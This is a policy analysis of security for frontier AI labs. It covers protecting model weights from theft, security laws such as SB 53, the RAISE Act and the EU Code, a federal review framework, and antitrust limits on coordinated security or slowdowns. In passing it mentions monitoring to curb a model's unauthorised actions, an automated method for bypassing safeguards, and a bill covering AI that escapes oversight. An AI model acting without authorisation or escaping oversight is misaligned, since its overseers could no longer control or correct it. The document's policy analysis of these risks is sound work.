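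An earlier change also supports the less generous reading. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that standard's security requirements to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but the company relaxed the requirements just before it had to meet them.

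Anthropic's own goals are easier to follow because it publishes them in a roadmap and grades its progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed one goal, an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. That goal concerned misuse rather than theft, and Anthropic set it and judged the result itself.

Better evidence of sincerity came on 30 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic had postponed the public release of its latest model and limited employees' use of it while improving safeguards and monitoring. Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic is also trying a two-week wait before it uses a frontier model to train future ones, and has given outside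 evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's.

None of the promises that depend on competitors seems to have required this interruption. It also restricts a model inside the lab, where the model could have helped with research; as far as anyone knows, the three earlier interruptions of 2026 did not. Anthropic therefore accepted some loss of speed while a rival was level with it, but it did so to prevent misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It is too early to know how much the delay will set the company back. A six-week pause is also much easier to accept than permanently slower research.

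Amodei (2026) thinks such examples spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After hearing this from a few candidates, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" probably works less well for protection against spies, because job candidates and customers can't see most of that protection, and strict vetting and rooms without phones may put some candidates off.

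A lab can show that a conditional promise is sincere by preparing to keep it, since the preparations for strict security that take longest barely disrupt research. Anthropic's prototype isolated environments are a modest step of this kind. A lab that promises to adopt strict security when its rivals do, but has prepared nothing, could not keep that promise until years after they agreed.

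## Security floors set by law or certification

A lab that fears falling behind by tightening security first would lose much less ground if a law required its rivals to tighten theirs at the same time. Governments and industry groups have imposed common security rules on hospitals, power companies, chemical plants and shops, often because competing firms had spent too little on protection. The record of these industries gives some idea of what makes a security floor work, although none of them was in a race like the one between AI labs.

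### RAND's comparison of American security rules

Mitch and colleagues interviewed experts and compared eight sets of American security rules (their text counts seven). The rules cover nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the power grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two groups of government contractors. For each set, they examined why it was created, who runs it and how it gets firms to comply. They found too little public data on the firms' security to tell which rules protected best, so the comparison is better evidence of whether firms followed the rules than of whether the rules stopped attackers.

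Four elements seemed necessary, and where one was weak, more firms fell short.

- **An overseer with authority and staff.** The federal office that enforces the health-record rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60, for more than a million organisations.
- **Clear security requirements.** These can prescribe particular measures, set goals, or vary with the risk.
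- **Independent checks.** The Defense Department at first let contractors certify themselves. In 2019, auditors found that contractors in a sample had not consistently applied the required controls, and some lacked basic protections such as a second login step. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Auditors of health-care organisations also found widespread failures after years of self-assessment.
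- **Consequences.** Regulators can fine a firm, withdraw its licence or contract, or name it publicly. They mostly give it time to fix the problem first.

Mitch and colleagues also argue that common rules can weaken the competitive reason to neglect security if firms trust that their peers are held to the same standard. AI labs can see very little of each other's security, so that trust would have to come from the independent checks.

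### Card payments, power grids and chemical plants

Shops, banks and payment processors all handle the same card numbers, so a thief can steal them from whichever firm has the weakest security. After widespread fraud, the card industry wrote its own standard, with 12 requirements under six goals. The requirements are detailed because the firms handle similar data in similar ways, but a firm that cannot meet one as written may achieve the same objective another way.

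The payment card standard's main weakness is verification. Many firms rely on automated scans of their networks, and independent tests found that some scanning tools missed known flaws, so some firms were certified despite serious weaknesses. Card networks can at least punish firms they catch, because they set the terms on which shops accept cards, and few shops can do without them. No one has comparable power over AI labs. Chip makers and cloud companies come closest, but they would have to turn away some of their largest customers, and Google designs its own chips.

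The power grid began with voluntary standards. In 1965, a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to run common standards. Some companies did not fully follow the standards, and NERC could not force them to comply. It asked Congress for help and received the authority to penalise violators in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

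Today the electricity industry drafts the standards, and a federal commission approves and enforces them. Compliance is now compulsory, but in 2019 government auditors found that NERC's cybersecurity rules still left out some practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. The AI labs' joint pledges resemble NERC's early years, when compliance was voluntary, except that NERC already had a common standard.

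The government set security rules for chemical plants because an attack on one could harm people who had no dealings with it. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of these sites. The rules applied only to sites with large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals and set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems. Each site wrote its own plan for reaching them, and inspectors reviewed the plan and helped improve it. For instance, a university could control access to its chemistry building instead of fencing the campus. AI labs also differ in their buildings, chips and research methods, so the same approach might suit them.

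However, by 2020 the government had gone more than a decade without updating the programme's cybersecurity guidance, and some sites no longer found it relevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce it. The possibility of a similar lapse matters for AI because secure chips and buildings take years to prepare. A lab will hesitate to pay for them if it thinks the law may expire before its rivals have paid for theirs.

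### Four options for AI, and what cheating would cost

From these cases, Mitch and colleagues developed four options for AI and rated each one. In the last column, "low" means a heavy burden.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Security as a condition of selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
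| Certification by an industry group | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These are informed judgments, because the data could not support a ranking by results. Only the first option would bind every lab with a high-risk model. A lab could avoid the second by giving up federal contracts and the third by not joining.

Under the first option, Congress would give a body in the Commerce Department power over labs whose training computation exceeds a set amount. The most closely supervised labs would have to meet a fixed baseline, perhaps close to SL3, and further goals at SL3 to SL4, including keeping state attackers away from the weights. Government hackers would test their defences. A lab that failed might get 30 days to fix a critical problem or 90 days for a moderate one. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, plus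 perhaps $5 million a day, up to a cap of, say, 2 percent of annual revenue.

The payoff table adapted earlier from Han and colleagues allows a rough test of that cap. Suppose theft has a 50 percent chance of wiping out an unhardened lab's payoff, the point at which two labs start to gain from hardening together. At that risk, a lab whose rival stays hardened earns more by secretly dropping its security than by complying. The table gives the fine that would cancel this gain, as a share of the cheating lab's revenue.

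| Speed lost by hardening | Fine needed if inspectors always catch the lab | If they catch it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 14% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| 33% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

A 2 percent cap would be enough if strict security slowed labs by 3 percent, but far too low if it slowed them by 14 percent. The exact figures depend on the example, in which hardening is also expensive. The proposal's power to halt a lab's training or releases after severe or repeated violations is probably a more effective threat, because it would take away the speed the lab had gained by cheating.

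### Publishing a plan and reaching a level

A law sets a security floor only if it requires labs to protect their model weights to a minimum standard. Most current AI rules just require labs to say how they protect the weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), each developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against outsiders and its own staff, but the law sets no minimum level of security. The developer may redact details to protect its security or trade secrets.

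This makes a lab's written promises binding, which the voluntary pledges did not do. But a lab that promises more risks more violations, so its lawyers have a reason to keep its promises modest. A lab can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

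SB 53 also requires little disclosure of theft. A developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. It would not have to report the theft if a foreign intelligence service quietly used the stolen model for research.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules. "Reasonable" is vague, but a court could have compared a careless lab with its peers. The governor negotiated amendments, which became law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Like California's law, the amended version requires large developers to publish a framework. Davis Polk's *New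 York joins California* says this framework must describe "in detail" how the developer secures its unreleased weights.

New York goes further than California in two ways. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White point out that developers must disclose an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. An active office might at least require descriptions specific enough to compare.

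Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026. But a lab with a weak framework could pass every year if auditors only check whether it follows that framework. Khan makes this criticism of the audits in OpenAI's proposed federal law.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a set level of security. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it will defend against. These must include at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Signatories then adopt a list of measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. According to the security industry association ASIS, the measures include background checks, training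 on insider threats and independent security reviews. Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if its risks, including those from theft, are acceptable.

Under the Code, a lab must defend against state attackers only if it should expect them, given what its models can do. The Commission could reasonably argue that any lab with a leading hacking model should expect them, but the Code lets the lab judge first. The Code's third draft was apparently firmer, since METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template for companies' safety plans that seems to follow that draft, called for at least SL3. The final Code mentions RAND's report on model weights only as an example of relevant guidance.

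Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying EU law is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office which goal they chose, what measures they took and why they replaced any of the listed measures. The Office can therefore compare labs that cannot see each other's defences. The Office would help the labs further if it could confirm that each had met a stated level, without sharing the details.

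### The unpublished federal framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order calls for protections against leaks and disloyal insiders while the government has access, and it explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

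The leading companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House in early August, but the administration has not published it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan also cites an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, where "employees" seems to include the lab's own staff.

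If so, the framework is the nearest thing American labs have to a common security rule for unreleased models, but it covers each model for a month at most. A spy could steal the weights before the lab submitted the model or after it came back. The limit on staff would also delay research, but probably not by much, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 20 percent more productive, Cotra's formula implies a loss of about 9 percent of the month's software progress, or less than three days. The loss would be larger if each new model improved much more on the last.

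*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the process is voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, points to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. This is good evidence that labs find such requests hard to refuse.

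The government may therefore already be able to enforce a security floor without a new law. But a secret rule gives labs little assurance about one another's security. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that officials had not clearly defined its main terms. A lab that was not present cannot know what its rivals have to do, and a rule that depends on one administration's informal pressure may not last as long as it takes to build a secure data centre.

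### Which labs to cover

In the earlier example of five equal labs, a state had a 41 percent chance of stealing at least one model when all five had hardened their security, and a 74 percent chance when one had not. Exempting a single frontier lab could therefore undo much of the benefit of a security floor.

California's revenue test leaves a gap. A new company with rich investors and few customers could train a frontier model and still have less than $500 million in revenue, so it would not have to publish a framework. A test based on what the model can do would be better for security. The EU's Code takes a step in this direction. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

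Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and both California and Mitch and colleagues set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, as it did on average between 2012 and 2023, developers could match a model trained at that threshold with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. California requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. A federal floor could use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide how much security they need.

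### Which level, and how soon

A floor at SL3 would mainly affect the labs with the weakest security. It would slow the leading labs only a little, because they already roughly meet that standard, but it would not be enough to stop the most capable state intelligence services. Because no lab has reached SL4, a law that required it immediately would either go unenforced or stop most frontier development.

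The rule could come in stages. Labs would first have to reach SL3, pass an inspection, and start ordering secure hardware and preparing buildings for SL4. These preparations barely affect researchers. The disruptive measures, such as approval for code that accesses the weights, would follow on a common date or when models crossed a stated threshold. A common date would remove much of the temptation to delay that weakens the SL5 Task Force's six-month plan, because no lab would gain on the others by waiting.

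The labs would not all lose the same amount of speed, however. The ban on network links between weight enclaves, for example, would mainly slow labs that train across several sites. Goals like those for chemical plants would reduce the difference by letting each lab find the solution that slows it least. The regulator would then have to judge whether that solution was good enough, which takes more skill than checking a list. Mitch and colleagues suggest fixed rules for basic measures and goals for the harder ones, which seems the best compromise.

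Khan warns that Congress might override state laws, as OpenAI proposes, before the federal government has the methods and staff to replace them. OpenAI's plan would also let a developer release a model without penalty if the government missed its deadline for testing it, which is most likely when the agency is busy. Khan suggests a short extension instead. Similarly, a lab should not be able to lower its defences because a security inspection is late.

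### Who should inspect

Governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many firms to inspect. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government staff could inspect them, perhaps sooner and more independently than auditors whom the labs choose and pay. A staff of 60 investigators, the number that once policed a million health-care organisations, would provide about 12 for each lab.

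People who understand the systems are hard to recruit. Many of them work at the labs, earn far more than the government pays, and might want to return after working in government. Khan therefore recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before officials move to the labs. An office that held a detailed account of every lab's defences would also attract spies. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive evidence at the lab and taking away only the result.

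Any inspection should include simulated attacks, because a lab can have every required document and still be easy to steal from. Mitch and colleagues propose that hackers from the National Security Agency or the government's civilian cybersecurity agency carry out these attacks.

### Keeping room for smaller labs

Security has large fixed costs, so meeting a floor takes a larger share of revenue at small firms. Assuming the required level costs $100 million a year, a lab earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would spend about 0.15 percent of its revenue on it, while a lab with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 20 percent.

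Mitch and colleagues report that the defence industry's security rules have deterred some small businesses from government work, even though the government offers free advice and training. Khan describes such requirements as a barrier that a start-up meets just as it is about to join the frontier. Large labs may welcome a security floor because it could keep out smaller competitors.

If small labs' models are worth stealing, letting the labs rent security they cannot afford to build would be better than exempting them. A certified cloud provider, or a government facility of the kind Nevo proposes, could run weight enclaves for several small labs and divide the cost among them. One break-in might then expose several models, so a shared site would need better protection than any of its tenants would need alone. Labs well behind the frontier would face only light duties. Federal rules for cloud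 services already take this approach with providers whose data would do little harm if stolen.

### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Once a law defines how much security is enough, a manager can refuse to pay for more. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under rigid rules may complete the checklist and assume they are secure. The rules can also become outdated, as the chemical guidance did when nobody updated it for a decade, and this could happen much faster in AI.

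The objection is strongest where a floor would replace stronger security, which few labs now have. Where every lab is below the level needed to defend against states, a floor can raise security even if no lab exceeds it. Labs would also have a reason to exceed it, because they have trade secrets to protect. But if spies pick the easiest target, labs may stay only slightly above the minimum.

The effect of a security floor depends partly on how the law handles updates and liability. ARI argues that a federal agency should be able to set new standards as good practice develops and hold companies to them, whereas California's law provides only for annual recommendations. If meeting the floor protected a lab from any lawsuit over a theft, the lab would have little legal reason to do more. If courts treated compliance only as evidence of care, a lab that ignored an obvious danger could still be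 liable. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal does not settle how compliance would affect liability.

### Labs the floor cannot reach

A security floor puts labs on equal terms only with the rivals it covers. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict requirements could slow American developers and help competitors in countries such as China, where the rules may be looser. A government can reach some foreign labs by making security a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does through its AI law, but this doesn't affect a foreign lab that sells only in its own country. Labs that release their weights openly are also out of reach in practice, because anyone can copy a published model. Reports on the federal framework suggest that it leaves out open models altogether. Smaller American labs disagree about whether this helps them by sparing them the review or hurts them by steering customers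 towards models the government has approved.

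## Whether antitrust law lets labs agree on security

Labs that do not want to wait for a government to set a minimum security standard could agree to adopt the same protections. But they are competitors, and American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. A government rule avoids this problem. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that labs do not violate antitrust law when they pause development because a law requires it. A private agreement with the same effect might be illegal.

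### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since nearly every contract restrains someone, courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a lab that tightens its security or delays a model on its own does not violate it, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same.

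Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*. If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, a plaintiff usually has only to prove the agreement, and the competitors' reasons for it do not matter. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining the market and weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A lab could well win such a case, but it might first spend years in litigation and millions of dollars on lawyers and economists.

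The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, and state attorneys general can sue too. Private plaintiffs bring most cases, and those who win normally receive three times their actual loss. Even an unlikely defeat can therefore put a lab off. Suppose a joint security project is worth $2 million to a lab, and its lawyers see a 1 percent chance of losing a case in which customers prove a loss of $100 million. The expected payment is

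1% × 3 × $100 million = $3 million,

so the lab stays out. If the court could award only the actual loss, the expected payment would be $1 million and the lab would join. (The numbers are invented.)

### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the only question was how the ban affected competition. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

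A group of labs therefore could not defend a security agreement just by proving that a stolen model might kill people. They would have to show that the agreement helped competition, for example because customers get a more reliable product or because labs invest more in research when thieves cannot take the results. These are reasonable arguments for better security, but weaker ones for a joint delay.

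The economic case for a security floor could even hurt the labs in court. In Gan's model, a common rule works because no lab can gain on the others by moving faster. A plaintiff could call such a rule an agreement to stop competing on speed.

### What the law allows in joint standards

Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually accept this. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how the process can be abused. Many American states and cities adopt the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code as law. In 1980 the association was about to approve plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to vote against it at the annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

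The steel companies argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court disagreed and let a verdict against Allied Tube stand. It also explained that a private safety standard can help competition if it rests on objective expert judgment and the procedure for setting it prevents members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must judge a standards body's standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the authorities in advance has to pay only actual damages if it loses an antitrust case. The Act does not protect the companies that take part. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests involved and offer appeals. The Frontier Model Forum, which has six large members, would have trouble qualifying, so labs would be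 safer taking a draft such as the SL5 standard to an established standards organisation.

The companies themselves can get similar protection for joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the 2004 law amended. Two labs could use it to test a secure chip or develop a monitoring tool together. As Felstead explains, the protection requires a contract and excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or distribute their products, so it would not cover a joint delay.

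### Sharing threat data

The likely security agreement with the least antitrust risk is one to share technical information about attacks, such as the internet addresses an intruder used or a sample of the malicious code. This information doesn't reveal prices or release dates to competitors. In 2000 the Justice Department told an electricity research institute that it would not challenge a plan to share such information.

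By 2014, some companies were still reluctant to share threat data with competitors because their lawyers had warned of antitrust risks, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Justice Department and the FTC responded that April with a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information, defensive measures or related help for cybersecurity purposes. According to the article, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer.

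The 2015 act was temporary, and its protection has become unreliable. It lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress renewed it in February 2026, but only until the end of September. Unless Congress has extended it again, the exemption no longer covers new sharing. A draft AI bill would have kept it in force through fiscal year 2035, but ArcaMax reported that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long renewal. A lapse would bring back the doubts that the act was meant to remove, but it would not make sharing illegal, since courts could still approve it under the rule of reason.

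Even when in force, the act covers some threats to AI labs more clearly than others. A break-in at a lab's servers is an ordinary cybersecurity threat. Distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers, may only break the terms of service, and the act does not count an action that only breaches consumer terms as a threat.

Distillation is also where the Frontier Model Forum has been most cautious. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, but the distinction between identifying distillation and countering it makes legal sense. Members who compare the signs of distillation are exchanging technical facts, while deciding together which customers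 to cut off would come much closer to a boycott.

### Adopting a common standard

An agreement to meet the same security level should also fall under the rule of reason if the labs follow the advice in *Allied Tube*. They could let independent engineers write the standard, invite small labs to take part, and leave every company free to exceed the minimum. Compliance inspectors should not share one lab's release dates or prices with another, because Felstead warns that exchanging this information can help competitors coordinate even without a formal agreement.

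The legal risk of a security agreement rises with the penalty for leaving it. A purely voluntary standard carries the least risk, but a lab could drop it whenever a rival got ahead. If each lab would tighten its security once it knew the others had, an outside certifier could publish which labs had passed, and no lab would need to promise anything. But if each lab would rather cheat while the others stayed secure, the agreement would need penalties, and a court would look much more closely at competitors who punish one another for moving too fast.

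### Refusing to deal with insecure suppliers

Labs share cloud companies, contractors and equipment makers, so they might agree to buy only from those that pass a security test. This would put strong pressure on suppliers, but it would also be a group boycott, which courts have sometimes condemned *per se*.

The closest precedent is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A gas burner manufacturer failed to win the American Gas Association's seal of approval, and gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The manufacturer claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott, if the claims were true, would be illegal *per se*. In 1985, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* limited this automatic condemnation mainly to boycotts by groups that have market power or control something a competitor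 needs.

Frontier labs buy so much computing equipment that a court might well find that together they have such power. A small supplier that lost them all as customers in the same week would have an obvious reason to sue. The labs could reduce this risk by having an independent body certify suppliers under published criteria, then deciding separately whom to buy from. If they all rejected the same careless contractor, each could give its own reasons.

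### Delaying releases together

A promise by several labs not to release a model until it meets a security standard carries the most antitrust risk of these agreements, because it restricts output. Felstead considers how courts might treat such a promise by analysing "coordinated pausing", which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Under their proposal, developers would stop work on similar models whenever one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

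The legal risk depends on who makes the decision to pause. If each developer pauses separately under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract with each other to pause, they risk automatic condemnation. They could instead each hire the same auditor and promise to pause when the auditor reports that any of them has failed. Felstead thinks this could still count as a joint restriction, though independent tests would give the developers a better argument for the rule of reason. Courts have occasionally applied that rule to output restrictions in industries where competitors must cooperate to have a product, such as college football, whose teams need common rules.

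A security agreement could be narrower than coordinated pausing. If one lab failed an inspection, only that lab would have to wait, while its rivals could continue. This would reduce the antitrust risk but not remove it, because the labs would still have agreed in advance to limit their own output.

A similar difficulty arises with OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it could hardly assist the other project without that project's consent. Felstead therefore thinks carrying out the whole promise might create an illegal agreement, depending on the details.

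### Missing guidance

Labs could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000, until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines were general and did not bind courts, but they described how officials would judge a joint project and included "safety zones" for projects the agencies would normally leave alone.

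One of these zones covered joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. If there are about five frontier labs, as Khan estimates, a project between two of them might have qualified, but an industry-wide security project would not, because no labs would have been left to run independent efforts. Another zone covered partners whose combined market share was no more than 20 percent, which the largest labs would probably exceed. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier labs much, so the labs probably lost more reassurance than actual protection when the zones were withdrawn.

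A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Just Security says this often takes months, which is too long when researchers have found an urgent weakness. But the delay is not inevitable, since the antitrust agencies aimed to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days during the Covid-19 pandemic. Labs could also wait a few months for a letter about a security standard that takes years to implement.

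The agencies asked for comments on replacing the guidelines but had issued nothing specific to AI security by the summer of 2026. In a new statement, they could say that they do not object to sharing threat data or to an open standard. The main argument for legislation is that such a statement would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

### The 2026 bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create a new exemption. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version the same day. It covers the risk that an AI system could

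- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea through theft or distillation, or serve them in other ways, so as to seriously threaten national security;
- substantially help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- disrupt critical infrastructure;
- escape oversight or control;
- improve itself, or help other AI improve itself, in a way that creates one of these dangers;
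- be open to unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

Unauthorised access explicitly includes copying model weights, so protection against state attackers is clearly within the bill's scope.

The bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance, including software, equipment and staff, to deal with a covered risk. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce such a risk. Before a joint delay, companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

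A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. An action could meet the "exclusive" test only if no more than an insubstantial part of it had other purposes. Companies would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what they learned from competitors.

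The attorney general could still ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose or if their plan was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For instance, the government might argue that a long delay by American labs would help a more reckless foreign developer.

| Agreement | Legal risk today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
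| Sharing threat data | Low | Exempt if the companies prove good faith and an exclusive security purpose |
| Adopting a common standard | Fairly low if the standard is open and voluntary | Unclear unless the standard delays or limits AI work |
| Refusing to deal with insecure suppliers | High if the labs have market power together | No clear protection |
| Delaying releases together | Very high | Exempt after notice, with the same burden of proof |

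The bill would protect some parts of a security floor better than others. A promise to train advanced models only in secure facilities could count as a limit on training, but a promise to vet staff or buy approved hardware fits neither protected category well. The bill's provision on exchanging information and assistance also expressly excludes boycotts. Adding a few words about adopting security standards would make the bill much more useful to labs that want better security without a joint slowdown.

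A lab might also struggle to meet the exclusive-purpose test, because it wants a common delay partly to avoid losing customers to a faster rival. Its lawyers would say that doing so is only a condition for accepting a security measure, while a plaintiff would call it a second, commercial purpose. Since the exemption is a defence, the lab might have to hand over emails and defend itself at trial before learning which view the court accepted.

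A Just Security article argues that abuse of the exemption is highly unlikely, because companies would remain liable for anything outside it. The article is not neutral, since its writers had developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. They do not address one weakness, the secrecy of the notices. Customers could not learn from the Justice Department that several labs had agreed to hold back a product, so they would have trouble challenging an agreement whose real purpose was profit.

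Congress has shown some interest in an antitrust exemption. The American Institute of Physics's bill-tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* shows that Latta had also tried to add an earlier version to another bill. That version protected exchanges of information about coordinated delays, while the July bill protects the agreements themselves. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. In November, antitrust experts were still debating an exemption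 as a proposal.

### Amodei's request and the government's suspicion

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and asked for an exception to the usual ban on competitors working together. He warned that within as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

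FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The worry was that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing. The administration has since used similar language, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

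This objection applies to security as well as to slowdowns, since the leading labs could agree on a standard that start-ups cannot afford. That is a reason to watch who writes the standard and whether small labs can rent secure facilities, but a much weaker reason to stop labs from telling each other about a break-in.

News reports disagree about how much Amodei was asking for. The Associated Press described a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Law360 described the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Labs that wanted only to discuss security could accept far tighter limits on an exemption than labs that wanted to agree on the pace of research.

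### The subscriber suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers will have to show more than similar statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. The labs' behaviour since those statements does not look like a joint slowdown. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released models about a week apart that roughly tied for the highest score on Epoch's index. The subscribers would also have to prove that a slowdown had harmed them.

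Public statements can still be legally risky. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, with inviting its main competitor to collude through remarks its chief executive made on a call with investors. The FTC can act against such an invitation even if nobody accepts it, whereas private plaintiffs suing under Section 1 must show an agreement. So a chief executive who says the company would accept stricter security if its rivals did is safer addressing that request to the government than to the rivals.

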